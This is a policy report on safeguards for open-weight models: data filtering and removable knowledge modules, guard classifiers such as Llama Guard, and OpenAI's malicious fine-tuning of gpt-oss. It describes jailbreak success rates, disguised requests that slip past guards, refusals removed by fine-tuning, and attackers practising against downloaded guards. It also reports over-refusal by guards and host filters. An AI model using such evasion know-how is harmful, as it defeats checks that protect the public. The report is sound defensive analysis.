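*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) partly replicated *Deep Ignorance* in models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, and larger models were affected more. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost ability, so anyone with that data could reverse the effect of filtering, although doing so took more computing power for larger models.

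The most encouraging new result comes from *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge in models of up to about 1 billion parameters. Glarou and Jaggi filtered out medical documents and periodically interrupted pretraining to make the model worse at predicting some of the documents they had removed. At the largest size, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to bring the model back to the level of an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. General performance barely changed, though the model got somewhat worse at biology.

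The figure for filtering alone, 0.10 million tokens, is about the length of a novel and far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. Much of the gap probably comes from the tests. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical prose, which can improve as the model picks up the style and vocabulary of the papers. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions that required particular facts. Factual questions are closer to what a developer fears, but the comparison shows how much a claim of resistance depends on the test. Even the improved figure of about 2 million tokens is only the length of about 20 novels.

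In the same study, the amount of text needed to undo filtering alone fell slightly as the models grew ninefold. Larger models take more compute to train on the same text, so the compute an attacker needed still rose about sevenfold, which fits the protein result. But pretraining compute rises much faster with model size, so undoing the filter took a smaller fraction of the compute needed to build such a model from scratch.

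Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), whose lead author has also worked on making models tamper-resistant, directly challenge *Deep Ignorance* in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They report that the resistance measured in the *Deep Ignorance* models can shrink or even reverse when someone represents the same weights differently, without changing how the model behaves. They argue that a model's present ignorance doesn't determine how quickly it can learn. Their attacks were far shorter than the 10,000 steps in the original study, so they have not shown that the filtered models lose their advantage under longer attacks. But a developer can no longer cite the original result alone as proof that its filtered model is safe to publish.

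### GRAM: knowledge in removable modules

Filtering produces one model with one fixed set of gaps. A developer that wanted to keep virology in its closed model and leave it out of its open one would have to pay for pretraining twice. In July 2026 Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, proposed a cheaper way, called gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. Most of them work at the company AE Studio, which collaborated with Anthropic. The method works as follows:

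1. The developer sorts its training text into a large general collection and a small collection for each sensitive subject, such as virology.
2. For each subject, it adds a small group of extra neurons, called a module, to every layer of the model.
3. When the model trains on general text, its general weights learn as usual. Occasionally the developer also switches on a random module, so that the model gets used to working with or without one.
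4. When it trains on virology text, the general weights and the virology module make predictions together. The module always learns from the text, but the general weights learn from it only some of the time. The modules for other subjects stay off.
5. After training, the developer deletes the virology module, and most of what the model learned about virology goes with it. For an open release, it would do this before publishing the weights.

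Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* simplifies the fourth step by describing the general weights as frozen while the model trains on virology text. In the main experiment on real text, the general weights learned from about half of the sensitive batches. Letting them learn from more of these batches improves the model's performance on the subject but makes the knowledge harder to remove.

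Roland and colleagues first tried GRAM on a tiny model and 2 million children's stories sorted into 48 topics. They scored each model by the fraction of training an ordinary model needed to reach the same skill, so 0.5 means halfway through training. On the topics they kept, the GRAM model scored 0.95, compared with 0.96 for separate models trained on filtered data. On one topic they deleted, its score fell to 0.61, compared with 0.65 with filtering. The model still had considerable skill on the deleted topic, presumably because children's stories on different topics have so much in common.

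They then trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language. Deleting a module worked about as well as never having trained on the subject, and the rest of the model performed nearly as well as an ordinary one. Because the developer can keep or delete each of the four modules, a single training run gives sixteen possible models.

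GRAM did better than filtering when the labels were incomplete, as they usually would be for text from the web. With half of the labels missing, filtering left the model at 0.85 on the forbidden subjects, because the unlabelled virology stayed in the training data. GRAM left it at 0.60. Once a module has started to specialise in virology, it seems to absorb much of the unlabelled virology too.

The team repeated the experiment at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM did about as well as filtering at every size, and the gap between models with and without virology widened as the models grew. But Roland and colleagues note that the bigger models were still better at the deleted subject in absolute terms. A frontier model with its virology module removed might know more virology than a small model with its module intact.

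They also tested only a small attack, fine-tuning the models on about 0.5 million tokens per subject, some 600 times less than in *Deep Ignorance*. They expect an attacker with more resources to recover part of the knowledge. They measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help with a real task. They also don't know what happens when a developer then trains such a model to follow instructions and refuse, which a safety-tuned release would require. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

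### What missing knowledge costs a refused professional

Removing knowledge from a model slows a determined misuser more than refusal training does, but it is also worse for the professionals a safety-tuned release is supposed to attract. A virologist whose question a closed service has refused has little use for an open model that was not trained on virology. If the open model had the knowledge but refused to share it, the virologist could at least rephrase the question.

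How much this matters depends on the subject. Few people need the most dangerous parts of biology, and a laboratory could put its own papers in the prompt, since filtered models can use what they are given, though a misuser with the same papers could do so too. Security work is much harder to separate from misuse, as the Hugging Face case showed. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can remove offensive hacking knowledge without removing defensive knowledge, or the reverse, and Anthropic concedes that some knowledge may be too entangled for any method to separate.

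OpenAI's choices for gpt-oss roughly follow this division. It filtered biology data, and Wallace and colleagues report that the original model never refused during their hacking exercises. This suggests that the model's limited ability would have hindered a security team more than its safety training. However, the exercises were competition puzzles and simulated networks, so they don't prove that gpt-oss would have accepted Hugging Face's attack log.

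### What refusals do for people who never modify a model

Most people will run a model as they find it, so built-in refusals can stop casual misusers even if an expert could remove them. The released version of gpt-oss-120b scored zero on OpenAI's long-form questions about making biological weapons because it always refused to answer.

A safety-tuned release can reduce harm, though, only if it refuses more than the model the person would otherwise have used. Chinese open models also refused some of those questions, and OpenAI had to use jailbreak prompts to get answers from DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3. The main difference in 2025 seems to have been how easily people could bypass the refusals.

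In the best-known comparison, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested three DeepSeek models in September 2025 against GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the DeepSeek models gave detailed help with tasks such as phishing and malware in 95 to 100 per cent of cases, and the American models in 5 to 12 per cent.

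The test alone is unlikely to explain a gap that wide, even though the Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, presented the results as proof that American AI dominates. But the headline figure combines gpt-oss with three closed models, so it doesn't measure the benefit of choosing gpt-oss over DeepSeek. It also applies only to people who use a jailbreak.

Chinese developers have since improved, at least on plain requests. FAR.AI, a research organisation, reports in *Security Stress Test* that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism, but that its safeguards failed 98 to 100 per cent of the time under adversarial prompting. DeepSeek now refuses people who simply type a dangerous question, as gpt-oss does, so sending them to gpt-oss instead would gain little.

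GLM-5.2, the model that Hugging Face and Andrew Ng's team turned to, is harder to jailbreak. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tested it with 30 requests for hacking help, each clearly stating a malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even with a public jailbreak, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of ten tasks that required developing a working exploit. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models.

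This is close to ideal for security professionals, because the model refuses people who state a criminal purpose and does technical work for everyone else. But someone who intends misuse can get the same help by not saying so. Kimi K3's safeguards are similar or looser. When CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested the model, they did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive cyber operations.

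Given these results, biology is the clearest area where a safety-tuned American model might still do some good for people who never modify it. Even there the comparison is imperfect, because CAISI tested GLM-5.2 as a user would run it at home, but tested closed American models (GPT-5.5 and several versions of Opus) with their developers' extra classifiers switched on. Those classifiers are separate from the model, so publishing the weights of Opus would not have published them.

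## What do separate open classifiers such as Llama Guard add?

Closed services usually keep their classifiers private, but Meta, OpenAI, Alibaba and others have published some that anyone can download. These guard classifiers label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe, so whoever runs a model can block the unsafe ones. A company that builds a product on an open model can use one to get some of the protection a closed service has. Someone who runs the model for their own use gets that protection only if they choose to install a classifier, and few people who want a harmful answer would do so.

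### How a request passes through a guard

Most guard classifiers are themselves language models, trained to give a short verdict instead of a reply. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced Meta's version. Its input has four parts: a numbered list of hazard categories, an instruction to judge either the user's message or the AI's, the conversation itself, and the required output format. The model outputs either "safe" or "unsafe" followed by the numbers of the violated categories. The probability of the first word also serves as a score, so a deployer can make the filter stricter or looser.

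In one of their examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. A system that checks both sides would handle this as follows:

1. The deployer's software puts the question into a template with the hazard list and sends it to the guard.
2. The guard returns "safe", because the question is harmless, and the software passes it to the main model.
3. The main model writes its answer. The software holds this back and sends the question and answer together to the guard, asking for a verdict on the answer only.
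4. The guard returns "unsafe" and the number for criminal planning.
5. The software does whatever the deployer programmed it to do, which might be showing a standard refusal, logging the exchange or nothing at all.

Only the fifth step protects anybody, and it is ordinary software that the deployer controls. agentgateway, a program that sits between applications and models, can return the error "Content blocked by moderation policy".

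Deployers can also check only the prompts or only the answers. According to Meta's description of Llama Guard 4 on NVIDIA's site, checking prompts catches unsafe content before the model responds, while checking answers gives the model a chance to handle a risky question safely. In some of Meta's internal tests, checking prompts reduced violations more than checking answers did, but it also raised the overall refusal rate more. A deployer worried about over-refusal therefore has some reason to check only the answers.

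### From Llama Guard to Llama Guard 4

Inan and colleagues built the first Llama Guard on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the smallest available, to keep running costs low. Meta's in-house testers labelled 13,997 prompts and responses using six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, weapons, controlled substances, self-harm and criminal planning. Only 166 of the prompts fell under the weapons category, which included biological and chemical weapons.

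The team wanted the model to follow whatever list of categories it received rather than one it had memorised, so during training they sometimes deleted the violated category and changed the correct answer to "safe". A deployer can therefore remove or rewrite categories without retraining the model.

*AprielGuard* (2025), a paper about a competing guard, reports that Meta based Llama Guard 2 on Llama 3 and Llama Guard 3 on Llama 3.1. Llama Guard 3 supports eight languages, according to Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*. Llama Guard 4, released in April 2025, has 12 billion parameters and can judge images together with text. Meta made it from Llama 4 Scout, a model that sends each piece of text through a shared block of parameters and through other blocks chosen from a set of sixteen. Meta deleted those sixteen blocks, kept the shared one and trained the remaining model on labelled examples.

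Llama Guard's hazard list now has fourteen categories. Thirteen follow a taxonomy from MLCommons, an industry consortium, and Meta added one for abuse of tools that run code. It classes hacking, fraud and theft as non-violent crimes, and biological weapons as indiscriminate weapons.

Meta reports that, in its own test set, Llama Guard 4 flagged 69 per cent of unsafe English answers (its recall) and wrongly flagged 11 per cent of safe ones (its false positive rate). In seven other languages, recall was 43 per cent and the false positive rate was 3 per cent. Compared with Llama Guard 3, recall was four points higher in English and two points lower in the other languages.

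When unsafe answers are rare, a guard with an 11 per cent false positive rate blocks far more harmless answers than unsafe ones. If 10 of every 1,000 chatbot answers are unsafe, then at Meta's English rates the guard would catch about 7 of them and block about 109 harmless answers. Ordinary traffic probably contains fewer borderline answers than Meta's test set, so there may be fewer false alarms in practice, but a deployer would still have to choose between annoying customers and loosening the filter.

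Llama Guard 4 seems to be the newest version. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* calls it the latest, and *PGuard* (2026), published in November, still uses it for comparison. Meta released no new guard model with Muse Glimmer, its open model from August 2026.

### Guards that follow a written policy

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, in two sizes fine-tuned from the gpt-oss models. The deployer writes a policy in ordinary language and can read the model's reasoning about whether a piece of content violates it. A traditional classifier learns a policy indirectly, from thousands of labelled examples, so it has to be retrained when the policy changes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the example of a gaming forum that needs to find posts about cheating.

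This flexibility could help with over-refusal. A company serving security teams could write a policy that allows the analysis of attack logs, which a general ban on hacking might block. The guard still couldn't determine whether the person submitting the log was a defender. The deployer also has to write the policy, since OpenAI supplied no default. However, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (March 2026) provides ready-made policies for protecting teenagers.

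OpenAI's hardest test gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right about all of them. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard scored 46.3 per cent, GPT-5 43.2 per cent and the ordinary gpt-oss-120b 32.5 per cent, according to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and that reasoning about every item is slow and expensive. Its own services use small, fast classifiers to pick out what needs a closer look. Even so, safety reasoning has taken up to 16 per cent of all computing in some recent launches, which a small company might not be willing to pay for.

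Alibaba's Qwen3Guard is closer to Llama Guard but adds a third label, "controversial", which lets the deployer decide what to do with borderline cases. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes three sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and support for 119 languages and dialects. One variant checks an answer while the main model is still writing it, so a deployer can stop the answer before it is finished.

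### Outside tests of accuracy

The guards generally did worse in outside tests than their developers' figures suggest, especially on requests that don't look harmful at first. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten open guards on 1,445 English prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, at 85.3 per cent, but it got 91.0 per cent right on prompts from public datasets and only 33.8 per cent on 145 prompts written for the study. Young suspects that some guards had trained on the public prompts or very similar ones. Llama Guard 3 8B allowed 97 per cent of the harmless prompts but caught only 22 per cent of the harmful ones. Many of those were jailbreaks, for which Meta offers a separate detector called Prompt Guard.

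The 145 new prompts are a small sample, and Young designed them to get past guards. In one prompt that Young counts as an attack, someone claims to work for a vendor and asks how to get access to the company's vendor database. A real vendor might write the same thing. A guard that flagged every such message would score better in this test but refuse more legitimate users. So the drop to 33.8 per cent partly reflects requests that no classifier could judge from the text alone.

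In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested guards in 13 language settings. They wrote plain requests that violated rules from regional AI regulations, then disguised the requests as professional or bureaucratic inquiries, and finally added text designed to fool a guard. They also ran the guards on six older multilingual benchmarks, where they measured F1, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. A perfect F1 score is 1.

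| Test | Llama Guard 4 | Qwen3Guard-8B | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests caught | 30% | 44% | 94% |
| Disguised requests caught | 16% | 4% | 72% |
| Disguised requests with added attack text caught | 19% | 3% | 43% |
| Average F1 on six older benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The comparison in the first three rows favours gpt-oss-safeguard, because Zhao and colleagues gave it the relevant rule with each request, while the other two relied on their own categories. gpt-oss-safeguard also wrongly flagged 27 per cent of the harmless requests that closely resembled the plain harmful ones. On the older benchmarks it was barely ahead of Qwen3Guard. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) likewise found almost no difference between gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, with average scores of 81.8 and 82.1. Zhao and colleagues' own guard caught 92 per cent of the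 attacks in the third row, but they trained it on data made in the same way as the test, so the result is weak evidence of how it would do on attacks from elsewhere.

Llama Guard can score low even in English, so language doesn't fully explain its low scores. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which also promotes a competing product, reports results from a multilingual test of toxic prompts. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 38 out of 100 in English and 42 on average across languages, while Qwen3Guard-8B scored about 92 and 85, respectively. Llama Guard's scores may be low partly because Meta's hazard list doesn't count some of those prompts as unsafe.

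The drop is clearer for less widely supported languages. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) used questions from experts in six African countries to create policies and conversations, then translated them into ten African languages. The F1 score of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b fell from 97 in English to 78 when both policy and conversation were in the local language. Qwen3Guard fell from 64 to 42 and Llama Guard 3 from 50 to 38. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard fell furthest, from 95 to 52. Some of the loss may come from machine translation, though the team discarded the worst translations. The ordinary gpt-oss-20b did nearly as well as the guard made from it, scoring 98 in English and 75 in the local languages, so a deployer could have used the ordinary model instead.

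### Who can leave the guard out

A weak filter still has some effect if users cannot turn it off. When a company hosts a chatbot, the filter runs on the company's computers, and customers can only try to word their requests to get past it. With agentgateway, for example, a customer's software can send its own moderation setting, but the gateway replaces it with the operator's.

Someone who downloads an open model decides whether to run a separate guard. The guard is even easier to avoid than built-in refusals, because the main model works without it.

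Muse Glimmer's model card, reproduced in DeepInfra's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, strongly recommends deploying the model with additional guardrails, and Meta's safety evaluations for common uses included filters on prompts and answers. But the list of released files includes no guard model. Someone who downloads only those files gets the model's safety training without the filters, so the results for the filtered system don't apply. Adding Llama Guard 4 would require memory for another 12 billion parameters on a personal computer whose memory Glimmer may already nearly fill.

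Hosting companies are in between, since they could run a guard on every request. Nobody seems to have counted how many do so by default. The hosts that describe their practice mostly leave the choice to the developers who rent the models:

- In Fireworks AI's *Model guardrails*, the company says it applies none by default, and suggests Llama Guard or outside products to customers who want one.
- Together AI made Llama Guard available for more than 100 open models in December 2023, but developers had to request it with an extra parameter, as Together AI's *Filter responses of any model with Llama Guard* (2023) explains.
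- Meta's own hosting service offers moderation as a separate function that developers can call, described in Meta's *Moderations*.

Llama Guard 4 has also become harder to find hosted. Together AI doesn't offer it on its serverless service, according to the company's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, and LLM Gateway's *Llama Guard 4 12B* lists Groq's version as deactivated since March 2026.

Microsoft and Google apply their own content filters to at least some models they host. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) describes another case of over-refusal, in which these filters blocked some of the posts from the social network Bluesky that the models were supposed to judge.

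### What a published guard changes for refused users

A separate classifier such as Llama Guard can reduce harm from casual misusers who reach an open model through somebody else's product. Unlike a safety-tuned model, it doesn't depend on anyone choosing an American model, since a host can put it in front of GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. But a casual misuser who gets blocked can move to a host with no filter. The people a classifier protects most reliably are probably those who never chose a model, such as teenagers using a homework app, and closed services don't refuse most of them.

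A guard with a standard hazard list could bring back the refusals that professionals were trying to escape. A hosting company could avoid some of these refusals by using a policy written for security work. A team that runs its own model, as Hugging Face did, can leave the guard out.

Determined misusers can do the same. They can also download a guard and practise against it before attacking a service that uses it, which is a drawback of publishing one.

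Guards add almost no dangerous capability to what openly available models already provide, because they normally output a label. Young found that Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter guard answered the prompt instead of classifying it in 13.6 per cent of responses, and that a 5-billion-parameter guard from IBM did so in 11.1 per cent. This is a serious fault in a filter, but models that small give a misuser little that larger open models don't already offer. gpt-oss-safeguard can also hold a conversation, although OpenAI advises against using it that way. OpenAI added no biological or cybersecurity data when it trained this guard, so it relied on the worst-case tests it had already done for gpt-oss.

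## How is the worst case tested before release?

The case for safety-tuned releases assumes that a release adds little for people who remove its safeguards. OpenAI tried to check this before it published gpt-oss-120b, using a method it calls malicious fine-tuning (MFT). It trained private copies of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, then compared them with existing models. The copies stayed below the level that OpenAI treats as a serious new danger, and in biology they were usually a little ahead of the best Chinese open models of the time. MFT is a clear improvement on counting refusals, but it has several gaps. Meta reported nothing similar for the open model it released a year later.

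### Why a test of the released model is not enough

Developers of earlier open models usually estimated the danger by counting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues cite Google's first Gemma models and Meta's Llama 3 as examples. The refusal rate can be misleading because it describes the model as released, and an attacker can modify the model afterward. For example, gpt-oss-120b scored zero on OpenAI's long-form questions about biological weapons because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained it to stop refusing and gave it more training in biology, it outscored human experts on the same questions.

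*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, defines the safety gap as the difference in dangerous capability between a safeguarded model and a version modified to remove the safeguards. They measured it in biochemistry and hacking for two older model families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, at sizes from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. The gap widened as the models grew. Refusals may conceal far more dangerous knowledge in a large model than in a small one, so refusal tests are least informative about the capable models that professionals want.

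An attacker can also teach the model new skills. Wallace and colleagues point out that a company with no bad intent may make an open model better at dangerous tasks by fine-tuning it for ordinary science or security work. Their study therefore covers both removing refusals and adding skills.

### The attacker and the yardsticks

OpenAI imagines the attacker as a skilled team that understands machine learning and has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards it for good answers. The team can collect specialist data and spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but it can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. This last assumption makes sense, because a government that could build one would gain little from the release.

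This attacker may differ from a developer more in expertise than in money. OpenAI reports in its model card that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At an assumed rent of two dollars an hour, that is $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum. A team with that budget would still lack OpenAI's data and know-how, and the money for the experiments that come before a successful run.

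OpenAI played the attacker, training the model with the same reinforcement learning software it uses for its own reasoning models. This was extra training on an already trained model, so OpenAI expected targeted improvements rather than a large gain in general ability. Wallace and colleagues describe the training only in outline, and OpenAI kept the resulting models private, so the paper is of limited use as instructions.

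The test's threshold is High capability, as defined in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for severe risks. A model has High capability if it could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. In biology, this means giving novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below High, but by the time of the study it was treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so the threshold lay somewhere between the two.

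Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and one closed model, o3. They also included Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial search tool apparently built on DeepSeek R1, to estimate what an open model could do with a web browser. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals to represent the most someone could get from a closed service by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts.

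That version of o3 is a sensible reference point for High capability, but a generous estimate of what attackers could already get, because nobody outside OpenAI could use it and a real customer would have faced refusals and account monitoring.

### Biology

OpenAI trained the biology copy to search the web while it worked on a problem, because browsing had helped earlier models on such tests. It also trained the copy on biology questions from public and in-house collections. In early experiments the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the team added practice material for that skill. Assembling some of this data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have, so the result is a better guide to the upper limit.

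The team then ran four of its own tests on the model. Most of the expert scores come from people with a relevant doctorate and at least a year of laboratory work.

| Test | What it asks for | Expert score | gpt-oss-120b after malicious fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers about creating biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice answers about things people mostly learn by working in the field | 80% for the experts' most common answers, 63% for a strong individual | Between the two |
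| ProtocolQA | Short answers on what went wrong in a published laboratory procedure | 54% | Below the experts |
| TroubleshootingBench | The same for procedures that aren't online | 36.4% | Below the experts |

The 36.4 per cent for TroubleshootingBench is the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts, so it represents a good expert rather than an average one. On ProtocolQA, OpenAI also reports a median of 42 per cent among 19 scientists, which no model reached either.

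Much of the case that gpt-oss falls short of High in biology therefore rests on laboratory troubleshooting. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and reviewed OpenAI's method, noted that o3 had already beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. Troubleshooting is a plausible place to draw the line, because a novice with good written instructions still has to work out why an experiment failed, and an experienced colleague is most useful for that. But a model that improved on this one skill could lose the main evidence that it is safe. OpenAI used the extra practice material to test whether an attacker could bring this about, and did not succeed, at least with a fairly small amount of data.

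The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on Tacit Knowledge and lower on everything else. OpenAI's model card shows o3 ahead on Tacit Knowledge too, probably because the card's results come from the final release and the paper's come from a slightly earlier version.

The results against the Chinese models were closer. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was about level with Kimi K2 on Tacit Knowledge and slightly better than DeepSeek R1 on ProtocolQA. On Gryphon Free Response, its differences from all three Chinese models were within the margin of error. It was clearly better than them only on TroubleshootingBench, where the original gpt-oss was also clearly better than them.

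SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran further tests with OpenAI, covering work with dangerous pathogens, molecular biology methods, virology troubleshooting and knowledge that few specialists have. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. SecureBio also tried longer design tasks and questioned the model by hand, and overall it rated the model below o3 in reliability and depth. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio's analysis, so OpenAI compared them itself and found them competitive with its fine-tuned model.

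Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing the refusals and to browsing. This is more reassuring about rich attackers, whose money seems to buy little beyond that, than about poor ones. The released gpt-oss can already browse, so someone who downloads a copy with the refusals stripped out may get most of the dangerous capability OpenAI measured, without paying for any training.

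### Cybersecurity

For hacking, OpenAI used capture-the-flag challenges, competition puzzles in which players break into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. It trained the model on 264 challenges at high-school level, university level or no assigned level, and kept the professional ones for the final test. The model worked in a command-line environment with standard security tools and could search the web, except for sites OpenAI had blocked because they contained solutions.

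The training raised scores on the professional challenges by less than the margin of error, leaving them about 3 points below o3's. Unlike in biology, there were no refusals to remove. The model didn't browse in 74 per cent of its attempts, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4 per cent. Most of its failures came from wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools, ignoring hints or abandoning promising approaches too early, rather than from a lack of security knowledge. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss at length on such general skills, so a little more practice on hacking puzzles was unlikely to improve them.

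OpenAI also used five cyber ranges, simulated networks in which the model has to chain several steps together. In one of the easier ranges, the model must exploit a badly written web server, obtain cloud credentials and use them to reach another machine. Every model, including o3, scored 0 per cent without hints. Wallace and colleagues report some success with hints, but in the model card's tests of the final version, no model solved a range even with hints. They had no human scores for comparison, but expected a security professional to solve all five.

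A real attacker can keep trying, so the team estimated how much persistence would help. They fitted this formula to the model's scores on the professional challenges:

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here pass@k is the percentage of challenges solved at least once in k attempts, p is the chance of success on a single attempt, and α accounts for a model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. With a hypothetical p of 0.2, the model would need 7 attempts to reach 75 per cent if α is 1, and 39 if α is 0.5. For the real model, Wallace and colleagues estimate 367 attempts.

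They call this estimate naive, and it does seem rough. The main scores in the model card come from 16 attempts per challenge, so 367 is probably far beyond anything OpenAI observed. A caption in the paper also links hundreds of attempts to a target of 50 per cent rather than 75. It is clearer that someone searching open-source code for flaws on a private computer can make hundreds of attempts, while someone attacking a live system would risk being noticed.

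These results date from August 2025, when Wallace and colleagues considered the best models well below expert hackers. Less than a year later, OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face. Poor general competence as an agent held gpt-oss back, and newer open models are much better agents. A developer releasing one now can't assume that malicious fine-tuning will add as little as it did then.

### Where the estimate could be wrong

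OpenAI did not give the Chinese models the same training as gpt-oss or, in most cases, a browser. A determined attacker could have added both, so the comparison understates what existing open models could do and makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. Correcting this error would strengthen OpenAI's conclusion that the release added little, but it would also raise the estimate of what an attacker could do with open models in general. The fairest available comparison is between the unmodified models without browsing. On most of those tests, at least one rival scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

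Other limits of the tests could hide danger in gpt-oss itself. The training data was fairly small and patchy, with many cryptography puzzles but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The surrounding tools were simple, and other researchers have had better results by splitting a hacking task among several cooperating agents or by giving a model specialised software. OpenAI did try some alternatives. In the hacking tasks, it tried methods such as letting the model choose among several possible next steps, but none added more than four percentage points. In biology, having many copies of the model vote on an answer did not help, and OpenAI never put back the biology documents it had filtered out.

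A greater difficulty is that the tests measure the harm only indirectly. OpenAI defines High capability in biology by what a novice could do with the model's help, but it compared the model's answers with those of experts. Most of the questions were harmless substitutes for steps that might delay an attacker. A model could do well on them and still be little use to someone with no laboratory skills, or do poorly and still help a novice in some way that none of the questions covered. A trial with real novices doing harmless laboratory work would provide more direct evidence, but it would take far longer.

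The study also compares models only by their test scores, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge, though cost and convenience matter too. gpt-oss-120b fits on a single chip, while Kimi K2 is far too large for that. If two models contain equally dangerous knowledge, the one that is easier to run and retrain is probably more useful to an attacker with limited money. Some of the scores also have margins of error several points wide, about as large as many of the differences between models.

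OpenAI did not maliciously fine-tune gpt-oss for self-improvement, the third kind of risk its framework tracks. A model has high capability in this area if it is equivalent to giving each OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI ran ordinary tests of self-improvement on gpt-oss, including a version without refusals, and found it clearly below that level. It thought a little more training was unlikely to change the result, which was reasonable for a model of this size in 2025. It also put only the larger gpt-oss model through the full procedure, reasoning that the smaller one is less capable.

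No test before release can measure how dangerous a model will become as methods improve. OpenAI estimated what a skilled team could do with gpt-oss using the methods of mid-2025. An attacker today could use better agent software, or train gpt-oss on the answers of much stronger models. A developer can repeat the test every year, but if the danger has grown, the developer can't withdraw weights it has already released.

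In the abstract of their August 2025 paper, Wallace and colleagues wrote that their findings had contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. In the abstract of the version for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, they report the same findings but write instead that the results led them to believe the "net new harm" from the release is limited. The original wording was closer to the evidence, because the study measured only capability. Harm also depends on how many people try to misuse the model and whether something else stops them.

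### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method before the release. METR's account best shows how much outside scrutiny the study received.

METR's review was narrow in scope. OpenAI would consider recommendations only if they concerned catastrophic risk, would help it draw out or measure dangerous capabilities, and were feasible within 14 business days using data it could get. METR did not assess gpt-oss as a whole, and nobody asked it whether OpenAI should publish the weights. It worked from an early draft, a description of the training data, and records of tests on a different model, a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini. OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments afterwards, taking the reviewers' comments into account. METR then read the published paper but reports no independent testing of the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

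METR did the work under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions. At OpenAI's request, it did remove a passage comparing what the published paper and the earlier draft said about risk thresholds. OpenAI regards such drafts as confidential. Companies often require terms like these, and METR deserves credit for disclosing the edit, but the removal means readers can't see what changed on the point that worried METR most.

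METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Some led to improvements. For example, OpenAI fixed an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated the models' performance, then retested all the models. It also trained the model on material closer to ProtocolQA, stated its assumptions about the attacker and separated failures due to refusal from failures due to lack of knowledge.

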